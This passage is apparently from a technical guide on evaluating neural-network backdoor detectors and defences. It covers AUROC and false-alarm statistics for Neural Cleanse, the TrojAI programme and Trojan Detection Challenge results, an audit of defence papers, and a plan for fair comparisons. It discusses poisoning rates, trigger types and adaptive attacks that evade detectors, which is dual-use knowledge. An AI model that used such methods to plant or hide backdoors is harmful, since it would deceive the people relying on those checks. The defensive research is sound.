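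$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = r_j]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher, with ties counting half. It also equals the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves.

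An example pool has three backdoored models, with indices of 3.9, 2.6 and 1.4, and three clean ones, with indices of 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model has the higher index in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.78. At a threshold of 2, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model. Adding 3 to every index would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 2 would then flag all six models.

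A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor TPR at the low false positive rates that many users need. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 catches only about 30% of backdoored models at an FPR of 1%.

### Ten labels and a threshold of 2

If the mask norms of clean labels followed a normal distribution, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two scaled deviations below the median, where Neural Cleanse flags it. (The 95% that Wang and colleagues quote covers both tails, but the method ignores unusually large masks.) A clean model with ten independent labels would then have at least one low outlier with probability

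$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{10} \approx 0.21.$$

This 21% is only a rough guide, because the method uses the same ten norms to estimate the deviation. With ten normally distributed values, that estimate is typically off by around a third. If it is a third too low, a threshold of 2 is really 1.33 standard deviations, and the chance of a false alarm rises to 62%. If it is a third too high, the chance falls to 4%. On average, these errors push the rate above 21%. The labels are also not independent, because all ten share one median and one deviation.

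The false-alarm rate also depends on the shape of the distribution of mask norms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the norms can't be negative and that their distribution is not symmetric. They cite work showing that the median absolute deviation still works on such data, but that does not guarantee a 2.3% false-alarm rate per label. The table compares the normal approximation with the false alarms that Yang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse.

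| Dataset | Labels | False alarms, normal approximation | False alarms, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 38% |
| Part of Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 60% | 90% |

The approximation is close for CIFAR-10 but far off for the other two, too high for one and too low for the other. Even on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate differs between papers. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 20 clean ResNet-18 models and got no false alarms. If the true rate were 21%, that would happen only about 1% of the time. They gave the detector 500 clean images, while Yang and colleagues gave it 100, which may explain part of the difference.

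Under the same approximation, raising the threshold to about 2.57 would reduce the chance of flagging a clean ten-label model to 5%. All six backdoored models in the original Neural Cleanse experiments would still have exceeded this threshold, but models with weaker backdoors might not.

### Ten detections out of ten

Suppose that a detector catches all ten backdoored models in a pool. If its true detection rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{10}$. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its lower end is the value at which

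$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69.$$

The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%. A second detector that caught eight of the ten backdoored models would have an interval of 44% to 97%, which overlaps most of the first. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a detector that flags none of ten clean models could still have an FPR of 31%.

Running the detector again on the same models does not solve this problem. Each percentage from Yang and colleagues comes from 50 runs but only ten models. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same model, the extra runs add no information about how it would perform on new models. A score of 90% could mean that the detector always fails on one model, or that it fails occasionally on several. The number of failures for each model would distinguish these cases.

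### TrojAI

The largest pools come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They range from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

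In most rounds, NIST published a training pool and kept back a test pool and a holdout pool. Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on machines without internet access so that no team could examine the test models by hand. Teams could submit about twice a day and see their test scores, which let them tune a detector to the test pool. NIST kept the holdout pool to detect this tuning. In the round that NIST checked, detectors often did better on the training pool than on the other two, but not noticeably better on the test pool than on the holdout pool.

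| Image-classification round | Training models | Test models | Best AUROC for trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |

The early models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Some triggers were coloured polygons, on the sign or in the background, and others were Instagram-style filters that recoloured the whole picture. A model could have up to four triggers. Some triggers worked on only one source class, in one position or in one colour. NIST often added triggers to images of other classes without changing their labels, as in the mixed attack by Yang and colleagues.

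False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors, so NIST tried to build accurate models that were also hard to fool with adversarial examples. Some contestants added their own filters. Ex-Ray, from a Purdue University team, compares the features behind a reconstructed trigger with those that normally separate the two classes. If they largely match, it classifies the trigger as natural rather than planted. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

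NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 or 1. In August 2020, a trigger-inversion detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a probability of 50%. NIST eventually made AUROC the main measure.

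Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. But in September 2022, a team called PL-GIFT averaged an AUROC of 0.96 over its 19 qualifying detectors, compared with 0.86 for the best trigger-inversion result listed. The original Neural Cleanse was also far too slow for the August 2022 object-detection round, which allowed ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. Trigger inversion reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round, but on only 12 test models.

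Detectors that did well in one round often did not do well in another. NIST ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other rounds. Several December detectors did well on December's models, and some also did well on August's, but none of the strongest team's entries worked well on February's. Later entries from that team transferred better.

Averages over a varied pool can hide weaknesses that matter for CIFAR-10. In the September 2022 round, the selected detectors correctly classified 87% of models with more than 15 classes, but only 76% of those with fewer. Detection also fell by more than 20% on backdoored models without an Instagram filter, so a pool with many filters would have made the detectors look better. Even a large pool covers few of the possible combinations of settings. For the February 2021 round, NIST estimated that its settings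 allowed about 900 million models, and it analysed about 300.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with pools of models for four standard datasets that many papers also use: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, split equally into training, validation and test sets. If the organisers balanced every split, the test set contained 125 clean and 125 backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

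Half of the backdoors used a small patch and half used a full-image blend. Each patch had its own size, position and random black-and-white pattern, each blend used random noise, and the target labels were random. To make the backdoors hard to find, the organisers started from clean networks and added the backdoor with further training that kept each network similar to clean ones and taught it to ignore incorrect triggers.

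The CodaLab page for the *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) lists separate validation and test phases. Teams could submit five times a day during validation, but the validation leaderboard did not decide the final ranking.

The table gives the results on the test sets, in percent. MNTD detects backdoors with a classifier trained on the outputs of many clean and backdoored networks. In the final round, teams had to detect backdoors in 1,000 digit classifiers built with one of the best evasion methods from another track.

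| Method | Detection, AUROC | Target label, accuracy | Final round, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 99.98 | 98.6 | 100.00 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 55.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 28.6 | 49.8 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 41.6 | 49.0 |

The target-label track used a separate pool of 2,000 networks, all backdoored, so it measured only whether a method could identify the target label. The track on locating the trigger used another 2,000 networks. The best entry's predicted location overlapped the true patch by 28.4% (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse.

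Neural Cleanse was the best of the three baselines in every column, but the winners scored far higher. The team that won the detection track trained a regression model on simple statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well for digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A team that tied for first in the final round also classified the weights directly. Trigger inversion did better at identifying labels. A team that combined two newer inversion methods came second on that task with 96.2%.

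The gap between 99.98 and 73.7 arises partly because contestants could train their detectors on 1,000 labelled networks from the same source as the test set, about 500 of which had the same kinds of backdoor. Neural Cleanse does not need such a collection, and a customer who has downloaded a single model rarely has one. Mazeika and colleagues barred contestants from training more backdoored networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage.

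The evasion track exposed a flaw in using AUROC as a target for attackers. Teams tried to minimize the AUROC of fixed detectors, and some pushed it below 50%. But a user can turn an AUROC of 30% into 70% by reversing the detector's scores, so the attacker should aim for 50%.

The Zenodo dataset *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) includes the detection test set as a 7.7 GB download. Researchers can use it as a ready-made model pool, but they also need the true labels, which the organisers withheld from contestants.

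### Small and large pools

Papers on new detectors usually use much smaller pools. For each pool, the table gives the worst rates that a 95% confidence interval would still allow after a perfect result. The TrojAI rates assume that exactly half the test models were backdoored.

| Pool | Backdoored | Clean | Lowest TPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all experiments | 6 | 5 | 54% | 52% |
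| Yang and colleagues, one attack | 10 | 10 | 69% | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues, one attack | 20 | 20 | 83% | 17% |
| TrojAI, February 2021 | 144 | 144 | 97% | 3% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 500 | 500 | 99% | 1% |

The first row has only five clean models because the two Trojan models share one clean original. Its six backdoored models come from different datasets and attacks, so they don't represent any one kind of model.

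AUROC is just as uncertain in small pools. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.07 with ten clean and ten backdoored models, 0.02 with 144 of each and 0.01 with 500 of each. The two best trigger-inversion teams in TrojAI's February 2021 round scored 0.90 and 0.93, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

One advantage of small pools is that the models in each table row usually share a trigger type and poisoning rate, so a low score points to a specific weakness. Small pools can reveal large differences between detectors, such as 20 detections against none, but not small ones. Xu and colleagues report that BAN's average detection rate is 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's. In a single row of 20 models, a gap of ten percentage points is two models. The average over many rows is firmer evidence, but it depends on which attacks the researchers included.

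### When backdoors are rare

Test pools are usually half backdoored, but a collection of downloaded models probably is not. If a share $\pi$ of models is backdoored, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a company scans 1,000 ten-class models, of which ten are backdoored, with a detector that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 21%. It flags nine backdoored models and about 208 clean ones, so only 4% of its alarms are correct. In a pool with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 81% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the company's pool, a pass is more informative than an alarm, because only one of the 783 models that pass is backdoored, which reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.13%.

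Wang and colleagues overlook this when they write that an anomaly index above 3 means a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. Under their normal assumption, 99.7% is the share of clean labels that would lie closer to the median than that. The probability that a flagged model is infected also depends on how common backdoors are. With a threshold of 3, the approximate FPR for ten labels falls to 1.3%. Even if the TPR stayed at 90%, only about 40% of the company's alarms would be correct.

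For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to be 0.9% or lower. A test with ten clean models can't establish a rate that low. Bringing the upper end of the 95% interval down to 0.9% would take about 400 clean models with no false alarms.

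## Planning and judging a comparison

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published an audit of how researchers test backdoor defences. It covers 181 defence papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are among the most common baselines. For each of the 183 papers, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics used, and what the defence requires.

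CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. The five most popular attacks and the five most popular baseline defences all date from 2021 or earlier. The usual poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Only nine papers measured how stealthy their attacks were, and about 5% reported running times.

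Abad and colleagues report another of the audit's main figures inconsistently. They write in their introduction that over 73% of the defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", but in their conclusion that 73% used only those two. They also found that most papers use three datasets, so the first version is more likely to be right. It is also a milder criticism, because those papers may have used harder datasets as well. About 20% of all the papers used ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

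### Retests on other datasets

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences themselves, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K but not on CIFAR-10. They used four networks and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, on CIFAR-100 after six of the defences. The four networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy without an attack or a defence.

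| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% → 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 98.7 | 81.0 → 80.1 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 53.6 → 46.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 62.2 → 55.5 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 65.1 → 62.1 |
| Proactive Defensive Backdoor | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 64.6 → 60.5 |
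| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 → 9.1 |

The attacks also get stronger from left to right, so the rising numbers exaggerate how much the defences deteriorate. BadExpert, an input filter, did little to lower the ASR, so its row approximates the undefended ASR at each poisoning rate. Spectral Signatures is 25 points below BadExpert at 0.5% but only 3 points below at 20%, while the gap for Neural Attention Distillation grows from 35 points to 74. In BackdoorBench, too, filters get worse and some repairs get better as the poisoning rate rises. The comparison is only rough because Narcissus runs at fewer rates than the other attacks and some runs failed, so the columns average over different sets of models.

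On MNIST, several defences kept the ASR low at rates up to 5% but not at 20%. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, did best by far, with an ASR of at most 1.4% and a clean accuracy of about 71%. But it ruined the CIFAR-100 models, so a researcher who tested it on only one of these two datasets would have badly misjudged it. The failure on CIFAR-100 may be due to its settings, since Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its defaults and say that this probably made several look worse than they could.

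Some of the ImageNet-1K averages probably come from broken models rather than partly successful defences. Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of 42.9% or 50.0%, depending on the poisoning rate, with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Reback had ASRs of 50.0%, 57.1% and 62.5% and the same clean accuracy. These ASRs are simple fractions (42.9% is three sevenths and 62.5% is five eighths), as they would be if each model gave every image the same label and so had an ASR of either 0% or 100%. Both defences have such averages even at a poisoning rate of zero, where there is no backdoor.

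The undefended results varied widely too. On CIFAR-100, Blended had an average ASR of 51% on ResNet-18 and 99% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Pretraining may account for part of this gap. The transformer's clean accuracy was 91%, against 77% for ResNet-18, which suggests it was first trained on a larger dataset. On ImageNet-1K, the ASR gap between the two networks was only six points.

In a separate test, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. When an attack had worked, the detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on different networks but missed Narcissus. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The description mentions only poisoned models, so the test gives no false-alarm rate, a serious gap for UNICORN, which is prone to false alarms. Four members of the audit team also developed BAN.

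The retests cover only images and only 15 of the 183 defences. They are better evidence that results change with the dataset than that any particular defence is good or bad.

### The case for CIFAR-10

The successful retests took more than 170 days of computing time. Some defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using over 300 GB of memory. Abad and colleagues report ten repeated runs for only one setting, BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning. In that setting, the ASR varied a lot between runs for more than half of the defences.

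Repeating a test on many models takes much less time on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. FeatureRE takes about five minutes to check a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so 20 models take under two hours. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours per model, or about 11 months for 20 models. On their larger ImageNet datasets, they therefore compared BAN only with versions of BTI-DBF and used ten models per attack instead of 20.

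CIFAR-10 is also so widely used that researchers can reuse other people's results, poisoned images and models. A sensible plan is to do the repeats and dose tests on CIFAR-10, then run the few best defences on a dataset with at least 100 classes.

### Three papers, two attacks

Three papers with results for BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10 show which numbers a reader can compare. All three used ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues and Pu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, poisoned only 0.2%, or 100 images. Attack success rates (ASRs) are percentages.

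| Paper | Attack | Trigger | Opacity | Poisoning rate | Undefended ASR | Defended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | BadNets | 3-by-3 pattern | Not given | 5% | 99.4 | Fine-tuning 87.8; BAN 2.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Blended | Random noise | 0.2 | 5% | 100.0 | Fine-tuning 100.0; BAN 4.1 |
| Pu and colleagues | BadNets | 3-by-3 white square | Not given | 5% | 95.2 | Fine-tuning 96.8; Anti-Backdoor Learning 0.0; Mellivora Capensis 0.0 |
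| Pu and colleagues | Blended | Hello Kitty | 0.2 | 5% | 99.9 | Fine-tuning 100.0; Anti-Backdoor Learning 5.7; Mellivora Capensis 0.0 |
| He and colleagues | BadNets | "Default settings" | "Default settings" | 0.2% | 99.9 | Neural Cleanse 1.1; Spectral Signatures 0.5; Anti-Backdoor Learning 16.8 |
| He and colleagues | Blended | "Default settings" | "Default settings" | 0.2% | 89.7 | Neural Cleanse 82.5; Spectral Signatures 43.7; Anti-Backdoor Learning 57.2 |

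The safest comparisons are between defences that the same researchers applied to the same backdoored model. Xu and colleagues repaired their BadNets model with and without BAN's neuron noise, keeping the other training settings the same. The ASR was 2.0% with the noise and 87.8% without it, so the noise almost certainly caused the difference.

A three-point difference in ASR between two defences could be due to chance, even when both results come from the same paper. Xu and colleagues list BAN's ASR on Blended as 4.1% in one comparison and 1.0% in another, although the undefended model has the same clean accuracy and ASR in both.

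**Fine-tuning.** For Blended, the two papers and BackdoorBench agree, with BackdoorBench reporting an ASR of 99% after fine-tuning at the same poisoning rate. The patterns and training recipes differ, so this is fairly good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove a 5% Blended backdoor. For BadNets, the corresponding ASRs are 87.8% and 96.8% in the two papers but only 4% in BackdoorBench, although all three tests used a 3-by-3 patch. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 5% of the training data for 25 epochs, while Pu and colleagues used 2,000 images, ten epochs and one-fifth the learning rate. A new defence that beats one of these BadNets figures may only have beaten a weak fine-tuning recipe.

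BAN repairs a finished model using clean images, while Mellivora Capensis trains a new model from the poisoned dataset and needs no trusted images. Because of this difference, the two methods can't be ranked by their final ASRs on BadNets, which were 2.0% and 0.0% respectively. Clean accuracy was 92.1% after BAN and 85.7% after Mellivora Capensis, although the two research groups may have calculated it differently.

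**Anti-Backdoor Learning** looks much worse in the tests by He and colleagues, with 16.8% against 0.0% on BadNets and 57.2% against 5.7% on Blended. Fewer poisoned images would explain a difference in this direction, because at a 0.2% poisoning rate, at least 400 of the 500 images the method usually isolates must be clean. But Pu and colleagues also raised the loss threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.8, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the poisoning rate alone.

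Xu and colleagues detected all 20 of their Blended models with Neural Cleanse, while He and colleagues used it to repair models and measured an ASR of 82.5% afterwards. These results can't be compared directly, because a detection count can't be converted into an ASR and the poisoning rates differ by a factor of 25. He and colleagues' standard error over five runs was only 1.7 points, but it would have been about 18 if Neural Cleanse had fully repaired one model and left the other four unchanged. The method therefore had much the same effect in every run, but we can't tell from the ASR alone whether it missed the backdoor or repaired it badly.

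It is also unsafe to place the results of He and colleagues on another paper's dose curve. Their BadNets attack reached 99.9% success with 100 poisoned images, while BackdoorBench's reached 50% with 250. The trigger or the training must differ in some important way.

Their main experiment is a useful comparison, within one paper, between poisoning random images and poisoning images that a clean model found hard to distinguish from the target class. With the same number of poisoned images, choosing the hard ones raised the ASR of BadNets after Neural Cleanse from 1.1% to 24.6%, although it lowered the undefended ASR from 99.9% to 93.6%. It made almost no difference to Blended after Neural Cleanse. Two papers can use the same trigger and poisoning rate but still differ in which images were poisoned.

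### Matching the attacks

To say that a defence handles one attack better than another, a researcher has to decide what makes the two tests equal. The table lists four possibilities.

| What the researcher matches | What stays fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | The share of the training set that the attacker alters | Undefended ASR: at 0.5% in BackdoorBench, it was 50% for BadNets and 93% for Blended |
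| Number of poisoned images | How many images the attacker has to place | Undefended ASR and, between datasets, the poisoned share of the target class |
| Mask norm | Trigger size as Neural Cleanse measures it | Visibility and undefended ASR; SIG and WaNet have no true mask norm |
| Undefended ASR | How often the trigger works before the defence | The number of poisoned images, visibility and ease of detection |

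Yang and colleagues match attacks by undefended ASR. To make detection as hard as possible, they look for the lowest poisoning rate that gives each attack an ASR of about 90%. For attacks on all classes of CIFAR-10, the chosen rates ran from 0.1% (50 images) for BadNets to 5% (2,500 images) for WaNet. The match was loose, with ASRs from 84.5% for WaNet to 99.9% for BadNets. BadNets would probably have reached 90% with fewer than 50 images.

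A researcher has to find these poisoning rates for the network and training recipe in use, and can't copy them from another paper. In BackdoorBench, for example, BadNets had an ASR of only 1.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. One way to find them is to train a few models at widely spaced rates and interpolate. The next table interpolates between BackdoorBench's results for PreAct-ResNet18 on a logarithmic scale.

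| Attack | ASR at a 0.5% rate | Estimated rate for a 90% ASR | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 93.3% | 0.43% | about 220 |
| Sample-specific | 35.7% | 3.5% | about 1,700 |
| BadNets | 50.1% | 5.8% | about 2,900 |

These estimates are starting points, and the researcher still has to train models at those rates and check the ASR. BadNets here needs 13 times as many poisoned images as Blended to reach the same ASR, which would make it much easier for someone inspecting the data to find. A table of matched ASRs doesn't show this difference.

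Matching attacks by ASR works poorly near 100%, where the ASR can hardly rise but the backdoor may still become easier to detect. When Yang and colleagues tested Bpp, the attack that reduces the number of colours, its ASR was already 99.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the detector MMBD found none of the backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MMBD found 66%. Matching at about 90% leaves more room to see differences in strength, but it doesn't make the attacks equally easy to detect.

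For attacks on one source class, the attack success rate (ASR) on that class may not show how selective the trigger is. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, BadNets and WaNet had similar ASRs on the source class (92% and 91%), but the BadNets trigger also sent 54% of images from other classes to the target label, compared with 4% for WaNet.

Testing at several doses avoids relying on one matching rule, provided the lowest dose is low enough. Xu and colleagues tested BAN's repair on BadNets at nine poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, and the final ASR stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. But the undefended ASR was already 98.7% at the lowest rate, so the tests missed the range in which the backdoor only partly works, where several other defences have trouble.

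Such comparisons are even harder across papers. BTI-DBF's developers reported that it detected 100% of BadNets models at a 5% poisoning rate, while Yang and colleagues measured only 72% at 0.1%. They attribute the difference to the lower poisoning rate. But Xu and colleagues measured only 25% at 5%, so the detector's settings and the rule for counting a success probably matter too.

### A procedure

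The following plan is for a new comparison on CIFAR-10.

1. Write down what the attacker controls and what each defender has. If the attacker only supplies data, all the defences can start from the same poisoned dataset: some receive the data, and others receive a model trained on it. Give every repair method the same clean images, and list methods that need none separately.
2. Choose attacks that differ in kind. BadNets, Blended, SIG and the sample-specific attack cover an opaque patch, a faint full-image pattern, correct labels and a trigger that varies by image. All four need only poisoned data. Add WaNet or the input-aware attack if the attacker controls the training.
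3. Set each attack to an undefended ASR of about 90%, then repeat the test at a fixed rate such as 5%. At each dose, use a weaker and a stronger trigger. If computing time allows, sweep both trigger strength and poisoning rate instead.
4. Decide how to tune the defences before looking at any results. Either use the default settings for all of them or give each the same number of attempts.
5. Train clean models with the same recipe and run every defence on them. This gives the false-alarm rate and the cost to a user whose model was never backdoored. In the CIFAR-100 retests by Abad and colleagues, average clean accuracy without an attack was about 80% before any defence and 68% after Neural Attention Distillation.
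6. Repeat the training with new seeds, target labels and selections of poisoned images. Use the same models for every defence, and keep the result of each run as well as the average.
7. Measure running time on the same hardware, with and without a backdoor, because Abad and colleagues found that some defences take longer on clean models. Set a time limit in advance, and count a run that exceeds it as a failure. Leaving it out would improve the average of a defence that finishes only the easy cases.

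The plan also needs an adaptive attack, and a published attack described as "adaptive" may not be adapted to the defence under test. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on SSDT, an attack with a single source class and a trigger that varies by image. BAN detected all 20 backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none. SSDT makes poisoned and clean images look alike in the model's features, but BAN also relies on how the model responds to neuron noise, so the result doesn't show how well BAN would work against an attacker who trains the model to resist that noise.

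Yang and colleagues designed an attack against their own penalty, which discourages triggers that resemble the target class. They chose "dog" as the target and used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. As they raised the trigger's opacity from 0.2 to 0.8, the detection rate of MMBD with the penalty fell only from 100% to 90%. But an older attack, which trains the model to make poisoned and clean features indistinguishable, cut the rate to 40%. A tester should therefore use both existing attacks and attacks designed for the defence.

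Testing four attacks at two doses and two trigger strengths, with ten models per setting, requires 160 backdoored models, and 40 clean models bring the total to 200. At the speeds that Xu and colleagues measured for ResNet-18, BAN would check all 200 in about three hours and FeatureRE in about 17, excluding training time. Ten models per setting are enough to detect only large differences between detectors. Even if none of the 40 clean models caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. If the budget is smaller, dropping an attack or a trigger strength is better than training only one model per setting.
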